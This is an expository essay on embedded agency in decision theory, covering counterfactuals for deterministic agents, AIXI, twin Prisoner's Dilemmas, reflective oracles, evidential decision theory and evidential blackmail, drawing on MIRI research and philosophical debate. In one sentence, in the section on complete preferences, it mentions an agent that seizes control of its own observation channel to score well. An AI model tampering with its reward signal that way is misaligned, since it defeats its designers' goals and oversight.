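# The best action for an embedded agent in a fully known universe

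## What does it mean to ask for the best action of an agent inside its world?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its possible actions. An agent here is anything that selects actions based on preferences, such as a person, a company, or a computer program. Most decision theories follow the same outline, which is to list the actions, work out what each would lead to, and take the one with the best result.

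The outline becomes hard to follow when the agent is part of the world it acts on. A person is made of the same kind of matter as the room she sits in, and a robot's control program runs on a chip that the robot can drop. Researchers call such agents *embedded*. An embedded agent's action is a fact about its world, so a complete description of the world includes it. The actions the agent does not take are not in that description, but calling its action the best means comparing it with them.

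### The problem as researchers have posed it

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) stated the problem in general form in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research intended to reduce the risks of advanced AI. They asked for a theory of counterfactuals that would make it possible to specify "a procedure which always identifies the best action available to a given agent". Counterfactuals are statements about what would happen if something false were true, such as "if the bridge had been closed, she would have taken the ferry". The procedure takes a description of an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, and returns an action. Because it must always identify the best action, a rule that picks well in ordinary cases but badly in a few strange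 ones does not qualify.

The obvious way to find the best action is to evaluate what would happen if the agent took each available action, then return the one with the most preferred outcome. Soares and Fallenstein object that this is not yet a specification, because it leaves open which actions count as available and what "would happen" means. They illustrate the difficulty with a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so in this setting the agent will take exactly one action. To rank the alternatives, one has to say how the world would go if the agent's algorithm returned something that it does not in fact return.

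The bridge could have been closed, but a program that returns 5 could not have returned 10 while remaining the same program, any more than 7 could have been even. Philosophers call a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible a *counterpossible*, and the decision-theory literature also uses the terms *logical counterfactual* and *counterlogical*. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) concludes that reasoning about counterfactuals in deterministic settings requires reasoning about counterpossibles. It is also unclear how a different output from the agent's algorithm would affect the output of a copy, of the same algorithm in another programming language, or of a program that agrees with it 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein listed this as a separate open problem.

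In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) restated the question from the agent's point of view, asking how you can reason about what would happen if you took action B when you can prove that you will take action A. In the 2014 version an onlooker evaluates the agent, whereas in the 2019 version the agent has to evaluate itself while it decides, and what it knows about itself may interfere with this. An answer to the onlooker's question would define "best", but the agent would still need a way to apply the definition to itself.

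### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. The game is therefore a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of images. Finding his best action means taking the *arg max*, the input at which a function has its largest value. Alexei never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Agents like him, which stand outside their world and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs, are called *dualistic*.

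The standard mathematical model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does not know which world it faces, and it chooses its action at step *k* by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that represents a hypothesis about the environment, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. The length of the program in bits is ℓ(*q*), so a program of 10 bits has weight 1/1024 and a program of 11 bits has half that. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would respond to the actions *a* with exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* under consideration. This total serves as the probability of that course of events, and simpler worlds contribute more to it.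 The square bracket holds the reward from now until the final step *m*. The alternating signs in front of it describe planning backwards from the end. The agent finds the action with the highest weighted reward at the final step, uses that value to pick the action one step earlier, and continues back to the present.

This rule doesn't need a theory of counterfactuals. The actions are inputs to *q*, and a program that accepts inputs has a definite response to each of them, including those AIXI never sends, so *U*(*q*, *a*) is what would happen if AIXI took action *a*. *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work* notes that AIXI's actions affect the world in a well-defined way, whereas an embedded agent has to decide whether the causal, evidential or logical implications of its action are what count. The drawback of AIXI's setup is that none of its hypotheses describes a world containing AIXI,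 because every environment it considers is computable and AIXI itself is not.

The other character, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to improve. In an example adapted from Demski and Garrabrant, the agent is a program A that takes no input and returns either 5 or 10, and the world is a program that runs A and pays out that many dollars. For Alexei, the payout would be a function *f*, with *f*(5) = 5 and *f*(10) = 10, so the arg max is 10. Emmy's world is a closed program that contains A's code, takes no action as input, and prints one number when it runs. Demski and Garrabrant describe the attempt to optimise in such a world as a type error, a programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of object. Here, arg max is given a closed program when it needs a function from actions to rewards.

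### Three concessions

Real embedded agents have many other problems that are easy to mistake for this one. To set these aside, suppose that whoever asks for the best action has a complete description of the universe, unlimited computing power and a complete statement of the agent's preferences.

The complete description removes the problem of learning. A real agent has to infer what its world is like from what it observes, and for embedded agents even the theory of such inference is unfinished. Soares and Fallenstein ask which environments count as possible when every one of them must contain the agent, and how to measure their simplicity. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent is smaller than its world and so cannot store an accurate model of it in full detail. These problems don't arise for a questioner who has the full description, which includes the agent. If the laws of the universe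 involve chance, the description gives the probabilities.

Unlimited computing power removes a different kind of ignorance. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unable to tell where the ball will come out, because the consequences take too long to work out. Ordinary probability theory ignores this difficulty by treating reasoners as *logically omniscient*, meaning they know everything that follows from what they know. Unlimited computation makes that assumption harmless for questions about what programs do. Theorists sometimes go further and assume a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops.

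Much of the literature states such facts about programs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check any proof and search through all proofs in order. Because numbers can encode programs, "this program returns 10" can be written as a statement of arithmetic. If the program returns 10, a long enough search will find a proof that it does and a proof that it does not return 5. With unlimited computation, a search will therefore find a proof ruling out each action the agent does not take.

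Complete preferences remove the problem of specifying what the agent is after, which is hard even for a simple goal. *MIRI's Approach* describes a computer the size of Jupiter whose goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, and says nobody knows how to program it. Part of the reason is that the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after the model had replaced atoms with protons, neutrons and electrons. Complete preferences settle this in advance by giving every possible history of the universe a number, called its *utility*, with higher numbers for histories the agent prefers. When chance is involved, the usual standard is *expected utility*, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. Utilities have to be assigned to histories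 of the world rather than to the agent's observations because, as Soares and Fallenstein note, an agent that scores well on its observations has probably seized control of its own observation channel.

Given all three concessions, one can compute what the agent will do, what will happen as a result, and how good that outcome is. But this gives the utility of only the action the agent will take, with no utilities for other actions to compare it to.

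### Open in principle

Researchers describe the remaining problem as open *in principle*, and they usually illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued that no calculating machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move does. He was right that the Turk hid a human player, but wrong that no machine could play chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described how a machine could play perfectly. It would consider every possible move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards to find which moves force a win or a draw. The search is finite because the rules limit the length of a game.

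Searching every variation is also hopeless in practice. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of 40 moves a side, which gives some 10<sup>120</sup> variations. A machine that examined a million of them per second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Machines that could beat the world champion came nearly half a century later and relied on shortcuts, but it was clear after 1950 that such shortcuts were ways to approximate the move a full search would find.

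Shannon could describe his procedure because the rules of chess list the legal moves in every position and fix the position that results from each, including moves that no sensible player would make. AIXI's rule is a relative of Shannon's procedure that replaces the opponent's strongest reply with a weighted sum over what the environment might do. Both search through a function that has already been supplied. Nobody has supplied such a function for the embedded agent, so a faster computer does not help.

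### Is the ideal worth having?

Some people doubt that an answer would be useful. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers review five of MIRI's recent results, and outside academics reviewed most of them too. It concluded that the research programme had made limited progress and had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it might fund, though it called the second judgement "particularly tentative". Four of the results concerned uncertainty about logical facts and the fifth concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves, so the verdict bears on decision theory only indirectly. One reviewer expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it is useful, and doubted that foundational puzzles in logic would matter to them. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates something that would not work, the approximation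 will probably not work well either. He added that a principled decision theory is needed to pick the right version of the function "if the system takes that action". This is a good answer to the claim that heuristics make the ideal unnecessary, but it gives less support to the claim that the ideal must come first. Soares and Fallenstein themselves grant that in many fields application has preceded theory. Whichever side is right about the answer's usefulness, it remains an open question whether "the best action" has a definite meaning for an embedded agent.

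MIRI no longer has a team working on this problem, having eliminated its Agent Foundations group, according to Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). Work continues elsewhere, much of it on variants of AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses a version that treats its own actions as products of the same rules that generate its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an "embedded best response", in which the agent estimates an action's consequences from probabilities conditional on its taking that action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies an agent that predicts its own behaviour. It notes that one way of defining the value of the agent's actions would turn the agent from an evidential decision theorist, which considers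 what its action indicates, into a causal one, which considers what its action brings about. ALTER (2026), an organisation that works mainly on AI policy and standards, reports that the research group of Vanessa Kosoy, who earlier contributed to MIRI's programme, has funding until about the end of 2027.

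## Why does computing the whole universe not give the answer?

A short argument explains why. In it, the questioner has all three concessions, and both the agent and its universe are deterministic.

1. The agent takes exactly one action.
2. The questioner can compute which action it is.
3. To call an action the best is to rank it against the alternatives, so the actions that the agent does not take need values too.
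4. The description covers what happens given the action the agent takes, and the preferences give a value to every possible history. Neither settles which history would follow an action that the agent does not take.
5. The questioner therefore needs a further rule, which matches each untaken action with a history or with probabilities over histories.

The laws of physics may involve chance, which could give the agent more than one possible action. The description of the universe might then include a tiny probability that the agent turns right and a large one that it turns left, along with probabilities for what follows each turn. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, doubt that this helps much. They imagine an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. As an invented example, suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10,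 but the agent turns right only when a ray has damaged its circuits, and the damage subtracts 20. The agent ends up with −10 in the histories where it turns right, so left looks better, even though an undamaged agent that turned right would have collected 10. The probabilities let us calculate a number for the unlikely action, but treating that number as the action's value requires a further rule, and here that rule is a poor one. A universe can also involve chance everywhere except in the agent's program, in which case the agent still has only one possible action.

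If an action counts as best because it is the only possible one, then every deterministic agent is optimal, including a program that returns 5 in a universe where its reward is the number it returns. This definition is consistent and avoids ranking actions, but it removes the difference between a good chess move and a blunder, since a chess program can also make only the move it makes.

The laws of nature do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They apply to states of the universe that never occur as well as to the actual ones, so we could alter the starting state until the agent acts differently, then run the laws forward. But many different alterations would produce that action. In one altered state the agent has a faulty chip, in another it runs a different program, and in a third the money is in a different place. These states lead to different payouts.

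### Two best actions in one universe

The gap is clearest when two reasonable rules give opposite answers. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma that two identical deterministic agents play once. Each knows that the other is identical, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither cares what the other gets.

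One way to value the actions of the machine on the left is to vary what it does while holding its copy's action fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating brings 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*p*. Defecting brings 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever *p* is. Another way is to use the fact that both machines run the same program, so a different output from one means a different output from the other. Cooperating then brings 2 and defecting brings 1.

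| What varies | Cooperate | Defect | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left machine only | 2*p* | 2*p* + 1 | Defect |
| Both machines | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

A questioner with the full description doesn't need *p*, because she can compute what the copy does. Suppose the program defects, so each machine gets 1. If we vary only the left machine's action, it did as well as it could, because cooperating would have brought it 0. If we vary both machines' actions together, it made a mistake, because cooperating would have brought it 2. Running the simulation again can't settle which comparison is right, because people on both sides agree about everything in it and about the value of each outcome. They disagree about whether the other machine would also have cooperated if the left machine had.

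Many decision theorists hold that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy, since the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is the best action, and object that one machine cannot cooperate while its copy defects. That is true, but if the program defects, a world in which it makes both machines cooperate is impossible too, so impossibility alone cannot decide the case. Defenders of cooperation have to explain why the agent should consider the second impossible world but not the first.

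The dispute also arises with imperfect copies. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If that rate would hold whichever action the agent took, cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating yields more as long as the actions match more than 75% of the time. If the opponent's action would stay the same whatever the agent did, defecting still yields 1 more than cooperating.

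Classical game theory holds the other players' policies fixed, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats this as a replaceable assumption. Its agent reasons that if it took an action that its current policy gives zero probability, it would have to be in a universe other than the true one. It then values the action by averaging over the candidate universes, using probabilities fixed in advance. Under this rule, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma. However, a complete description of the true universe does not include the probabilities over candidate universes, so they must be supplied separately.

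Computing every true statement of the form "if the agent does this, the payout is that" does not supply the rule either, at least if the statements are read as in classical logic. There, such a statement is a *material conditional*, which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Consider again the program that returns 5 in a universe that pays out what it returns. "If the program returns 5, the payout is 5" is true, and the same statement with any other payout is false, so the action it takes has exactly one value. But "if the program returns 10, the payout is 10" is true only because the program does not return 10. For the same reason, it is also true that if the program returns 10, the payout is 0, and that if it returns 10, the payout is a million. The untaken action therefore has every value at once, and it can look better or worse than 5 depending on which statement is used. An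 agent that searches for proofs of such statements can run into the same problem. People who say that returning 10 *would* have paid 10 mean something stronger than a material conditional.

### Which actions are available?

All of these examples come with a list of actions, and Soares and Fallenstein also assume such a list so that they can focus on how to value the actions. A description that records only the positions of particles, or only the states of a computer's memory, does not identify which events are actions or which parts of the universe belong to the agent.

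In a deterministic universe, the laws and the starting state allow only the action the agent actually takes, so we can't identify its other options by asking what it is able to do. For a program that returns 5, returning 10 is as impossible as returning 7, yet whoever poses the problem counts 10 as an option but not 7.

One reply is to read the options from the agent's own code. If the program contains a loop that evaluates 5 and then 10, those are its options. This works for programs with such a loop, but many agents take shortcuts and never run through their alternatives. It also prevents us from criticizing bad agents, since a chess program that never considered castling would count as having made the best available move even when castling wins.

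It is also hard to define the boundary between the agent and its environment. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to create an oscillating circuit with a genetic algorithm, a method that improves designs by repeated variation and selection. The algorithm produced a circuit that used tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A list of possible actions based on the intended circuit would have omitted receiving radio signals. The boundary of an agent that spreads itself across several machines would be equally hard to define.

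Treating "the action" as separate from the rest of the universe can also leave out facts that matter. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that might overheat and whose actions need different amounts of computation. A model that represents the action as a single item, without the transistors that compute it, may leave out the heat produced by choosing the action. Causal methods start from such an item. They delete the equation for a variable and set the variable to a chosen value, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes, so somebody must first identify the variable.

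In the twin dilemma, the answer depends on where you draw the boundary around the agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that, depending on this boundary, you might think you control both copies or only your own. If the agent is the machine on the left, it is natural to hold the other machine fixed and defect. If the agent is the program, wherever it runs, both machines make the same choice and cooperating is better. Choosing a boundary therefore supplies part of the missing rule, but not all of it, because an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time is neither clearly inside the boundary nor clearly independent of what is inside.

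### Could a part of the universe know all this?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knew the laws of a deterministic universe and the position and momentum of every particle, and could therefore predict everything. Ismael (2019) asks in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* what would happen if such an intelligence were part of the universe and had to reveal its predictions to a machine that does the opposite of what it predicts. The machine can be very simple, such as a box with two lights that flashes red when it receives the prediction "green" and green when it receives "red". Determinism does not rule out such a box, and if the box works, any prediction it receives will be wrong. More time or computing power would not help the predictor, because the box always responds after receiving the prediction.

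Ismael concludes that no part of a universe can have the knowledge that Laplace imagined. In Newtonian physics, however many facts about the past a predictor has, something else could exist that would change what happens next. To predict with certainty, the predictor must also know that its facts are complete, and no amount of local observation can establish that. In special relativity, no signal travels faster than light, so some influences on an event even slightly in the future cannot yet have reached the predictor. A theorem by Wolpert, described in Scientific American, assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics and shows that a device inside a universe cannot predict everything in that universe, however much computing power it has.

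Even if the agent is given the complete description, the paradox can arise within the agent itself. For example, a program might work out its own action from the description and then do something else. If it finished the calculation and got 5, it would return 10, and the calculation would have been wrong. Demski and Garrabrant similarly conclude that if an agent resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells it, either the predictor is inaccurate or it does not reveal its prediction to the agent.

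This can happen even when no agent is designed to be contrary. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give the example of Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. If the first plays heads and the second predicts it, the second will play tails. But the first could have predicted that and played tails too. For every pair of choices, one player would do better by switching, and if each program runs the other's code to predict its choice, both run forever. Giving both programs a halting oracle does not solve the problem, because a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but cannot, in general, predict another machine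 that also has one.

Fallenstein and colleagues restore consistency with a different kind of oracle, which answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. For any machine *M* and probability *p*, the oracle can be asked whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. It must answer yes if that probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. An oracle that meets these conditions is called *reflective*.

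To see how this handles the contrary machine, let *M* ask the oracle whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than a half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were greater than a half, the oracle would always answer yes, making 1 − *q* equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − *q* were less than a half, the oracle would always answer no, making 1 − *q* equal to 1, also a contradiction. So *q* must be exactly a half, which means the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability and *M* returns 1 half the time.

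Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. The theorem guarantees a consistent set of answers but gives no way to find them. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, an ordinary program can approximate some of these oracles with guesses that converge on the right answers, but there is no general way to tell how close the guesses are.

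With a reflective oracle, agents can reason consistently about each other and themselves, but they still need values for the actions they do not take. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a table listing the outcome of each action, and they require the table to match the real world only for the action the agent takes. In their example, the world pays $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, and they supply a table with those two entries. But a table that wrongly listed $5 for action 0 would also meet the requirement. An agent using it would choose action 1 and receive $15, as the table predicted, so it would get $5 less than it could have and never test the entry for action 0.

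When several agents interact, Fallenstein and colleagues fill in the table by changing one agent's action and leaving the others' programs alone. They show that such agents always play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. In the twin dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both machines to defect. The oracle makes the machines' predictions consistent, but Fallenstein and colleagues chose to hold the copy's program fixed.

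### The theorist's question and the agent's question

"Full knowledge" can therefore belong either to a theorist outside the universe or to the agent who is trying to decide.

The theorist avoids the paradoxes of prediction because her calculation never reaches the box with two lights. She can work out what the box will do even when another machine inside the universe feeds it a prediction. But her calculation still gives no values for the actions the agent doesn't take. This is easy to miss because decision problems usually look simple from outside. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that they look simple because of how people write them down. Whoever poses a problem has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, and can then imagine filling the hole with another program. They regard making that division as most of the work. A theorist who receives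 only the closed universe has to make the division herself, and in the twin dilemma she could leave one hole or two.

If the agent knows what it will do, it is missing the same values that the theorist is missing, and its knowledge may also affect its choice. If it doesn't know, perhaps because it consults a reflective oracle or hasn't finished calculating, it can give each action some probability and estimate what would accompany it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that uncertainty can make such estimates well defined without making them reasonable. The agent that turns right only after a cosmic ray strike has a well-defined but mostly useless estimate for turning right.

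Demski and Garrabrant study agents that know their own actions because the case exposes a confusion that remains even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger pile of money. Their reason is not a concern that future machines will get into trouble by working out what they are about to do. People seem to make this choice easily. Someone who is sure she will take $10 rather than $5 may try to imagine taking the $5 and find no better explanation than that she has gone blind. Even with this absurd explanation, she sees that taking the $5 would be worse, and she takes the $10. A formal agent can be just as sure that it will take the $5, and an equally absurd explanation for taking the $10 can keep it from switching.

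## Can the agent value an action by conditioning on taking it?

One place to look for the missing values is in the agent's own probabilities. An agent that is unsure what it will do can estimate how good things are if it turns out to go right, and how good they are if it turns out to go left. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, makes these estimates the basis of choice. In the notation of Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, the agent chooses

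$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}P(e\mid a)\,u(e),\qquad\text{where}\quad P(e\mid a)=\frac{P(e\,\&\,a)}{P(a)}$$

Here *a* is an action, *e* is an outcome and *u*(*e*) is the outcome's utility. *P*(*e* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome conditional on the action, which equals the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the action. Suppose the program that returns 5 or 10, in a universe that pays out the number returned, assigns probability 0.6 to returning 10. The probability that it returns 10 and receives 10 is also 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 0.6 gives a conditional probability of 1, so returning 10 is worth 10. The same calculation makes returning 5 worth 5, so the program returns 10.

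Now suppose the program is certain that it will return 5. The probability that it returns 10 is zero, and so is the probability that it returns 10 and receives any given payout. The formula then gives 0/0, so the value of returning 10 is undefined, and the program can't compare it with the value of returning 5.

A *Bayesian* agent, whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, cannot easily avoid this certainty. Those laws assume logical omniscience, which means the agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including the fact that a given piece of code returns 5. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such an agent should know its own action if it knows its own source code. They add that dropping logical omniscience does not remove the problem, because a more limited reasoner may still work out what it will do.

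Everitt and colleagues avoid conditioning on an action with probability zero by requiring the agent's model of the world to give every action some positive probability, since otherwise the agent could not consider taking it. They also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, and they acknowledge that the model therefore does not match reality. This is acceptable for studying how agents plan, but it does not help someone who has a complete and correct description of the universe, because for her a positive probability on an action the agent won't take would be a mistake.

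### Is a little uncertainty enough?

One could reply that an agent can be uncertain about itself without making a mistake. It may know its program perfectly, but it cannot know that its hardware will run the program correctly. Every action then has a small positive probability, so the formula always returns a number.

The cosmic-ray agent, which goes right only when damaged, shows what kind of number this can be. Suppose the right-hand road is worth 100, the left-hand road is worth 10 and the damage costs 1,000. If damage has probability *p*, the value of going right is

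$$\frac{p\times(100-1000)}{p}=-900$$

The *p* cancels, so the result is the same whether the ray's probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The agent compares −900 with 10 and goes left.

Correcting this would take a lot of uncertainty of another kind. If *r* is the probability that the agent is damaged given that it goes right, the value of going right is 100 − 1000*r*, which is greater than 10 only if *r* is below 0.09. Undamaged right turns would have to be more than ten times as likely as damaged ones. But an agent that values going right at −900 never turns right while it is healthy, so *r* stays at 1 and the estimate doesn't change.

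As a forecast, −900 is correct. Someone who hears that the agent went right should expect to find it badly damaged, and Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent itself, conditional on going right, would pay a significant sum to be reset. But −900 is the wrong estimate for the agent to use when deciding where to go. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the error to correlations that conditioning introduces. The probabilities reflect what could cause the agent to go right, which has no bearing on what would happen if it did.

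In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a commenter called Gurkenglas proposed a more refined kind of uncertainty. The agent would give each untaken action an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any positive real number. These actions would never happen, and the probabilities would serve only to prevent division by zero. Garrabrant objected that an agent with no real chance of acting otherwise has no justification for its uncertainty. The agent could instead have a private source of random bits that occasionally changes its action. But if the designer also promises that those bits affect nothing else in the world, conditioning on them amounts to intervening on the agent's action, which is a causal counterfactual. In the cosmic-ray case, going right would be worth 100 if a harmless random switch caused it, but is worth −900 when the ray does. The value depends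 on which event the designer has made the cause of the unlikely action, not on how small the probability is.

Designers can also force the agent to try every action occasionally, or to take a different action whenever it proves which one it will take. Both remedies change the agent's behaviour to give it something better to condition on.

### Evidential blackmail

Conditioning can also make an agent choose badly when no action is especially unlikely. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. It believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher, known to be honest, has read the agent's source code, can predict its responses perfectly, and has found out whether there is a scandal. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million exactly when either there is no scandal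 and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. In the message, she explains this rule but doesn't reveal which case holds.

An agent that follows EDT pays because, conditional on paying, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas conditional on refusing, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying has no effect on whether the scandal happened, and an agent that would pay loses far more on average than one that would refuse.

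| Type of agent | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if asked | No message, loses $150m | Message, loses $100m | $100.2m |
| Refuses if asked | Message, loses $150m | No message, loses nothing | $0.6m |

Both agents suffer the scandal equally often, but the one that pays also loses $100 million whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. David Lewis called this kind of behaviour "an irrational policy of managing the news".

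Defenders of EDT have a standard answer to simpler cases, such as the toxoplasmosis problem. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, a parasite makes its hosts attracted to cats and also has unpleasant side effects. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Because hosts are more likely to pet kittens, petting is evidence of infection, so an agent that follows EDT doesn't pet the kitten, although refraining cures nothing. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge would avoid this error. It can notice its own attraction to the kitten, which is already evidence of infection. Once the agent has taken that attraction into account, petting the kitten gives it no further evidence about the parasite. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) uses a refined version of this idea, in which the evidence is the agent's changing inclination as it deliberates.

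Soares and Fallenstein designed the blackmail case so that Eells's defence would not apply. The researcher's rule links the scandal to the agent's final choice rather than to an earlier urge. However strongly an agent that has received the message feels inclined to pay, as long as it is uncertain what it will do, paying is still evidence against a scandal and refusing is evidence for one.

A defender of EDT can instead accept the verdict. Everitt and colleagues give EDT's general reply, which is that if an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, taking it should change the agent's beliefs about those states, whether or not it causes them. Here the evidence is perfect, because among agents that receive the message, all those that pay lose $100 million and all those that refuse lose $150 million. The defender can add that an EDT agent able to settle its response before any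 message arrived would choose to refuse, because refusing goes with an average loss of $0.6 million.

This answer is consistent, but it makes the best response depend on when the agent asks, and it relies on the agent's ignorance. A questioner with the complete description knows whether there was a scandal. If there was one and the message has arrived, she can infer that the agent will refuse, so paying has probability zero. Refusing has probability zero if the message has arrived and there was no scandal. Full knowledge removes the misleading correlation, but conditioning on the action the agent won't take again requires dividing by zero.

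### Deliberation and prediction

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to give the agent a probability for its own action. As Isaac Levi put it, deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak version says that an agent choosing among options does not give any of them a probability of zero or one. The strong version says that she gives them no probabilities at all. Either version would avoid the problem of an option with probability zero.

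Wolfgang Spohn and Levi argued for the strong version, and both began from a standard way of measuring belief. If someone would either buy or sell for $90 a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her *betting rate* is 90/200 and her probability of rain is 0.45. Spohn observed in 1977 that this method fails for bets on one's own actions, because the bettor can win by taking the action. She therefore cares only about how much she gains. In Rabinowicz's example, an agent slightly prefers B to A and needs a gain of more than 4 to make A the better choice. She accepts a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, a gain of 5, but declines one that costs 4 and pays 6, a gain of 2. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both, so no betting rate describes her behaviour, and Spohn concludes that she has no probability for doing A.

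Rabinowicz objects that this works only if the agent is sure that she will do A once she has bet on it. If she has doubts, even a large prize may not tempt her to bet. Suppose instead that she has no doubts because she trusts herself to be rational. If she can also work out which action is rational, then she is certain what she will do, and even the weak version forbids that certainty.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, imagines an agent that prefers *a* to *b* and can also bet on *a*. Since it can take the bet and then do *a*, it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. Its betting rate for *a* is therefore 1, which on the standard measure means it is certain that it will do *a*. Levi holds that an option the agent is certain not to take is no longer an option. Only the rational choices then remain as options, so the principles of rational choice have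 nothing to rule out. To prevent this, Levi does not let the agent assign probabilities to its present options. He accepts that it could do so without contradiction if those probabilities had no role in its bets, but he considers them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to accept a package without being willing to accept one part of it alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent may be willing to bet on *a* and do *a* without being willing to make the bet by itself. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both parts, so she has no reason for such doubts. That seems right about an agent in full control, but it also weakens his case. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation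 and Prediction*, point out that a bet on one's own action adds a reward for doing it. The price someone would pay for the bet therefore reveals her preferences and nothing about her beliefs. This makes bets a bad way to measure beliefs about one's own actions, but it doesn't show that agents lack such beliefs.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues against the view more broadly. Someone deciding between red and white wine is uncertain which she will choose, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. She may have had a probability for choosing red before she started deliberating, and she will have one afterwards. If she has none in between, she lost it without any new evidence, which breaks the usual rule for revising beliefs. The view also implies that if she believes her twin will choose whatever she chooses, she can have no probability for his choice either.

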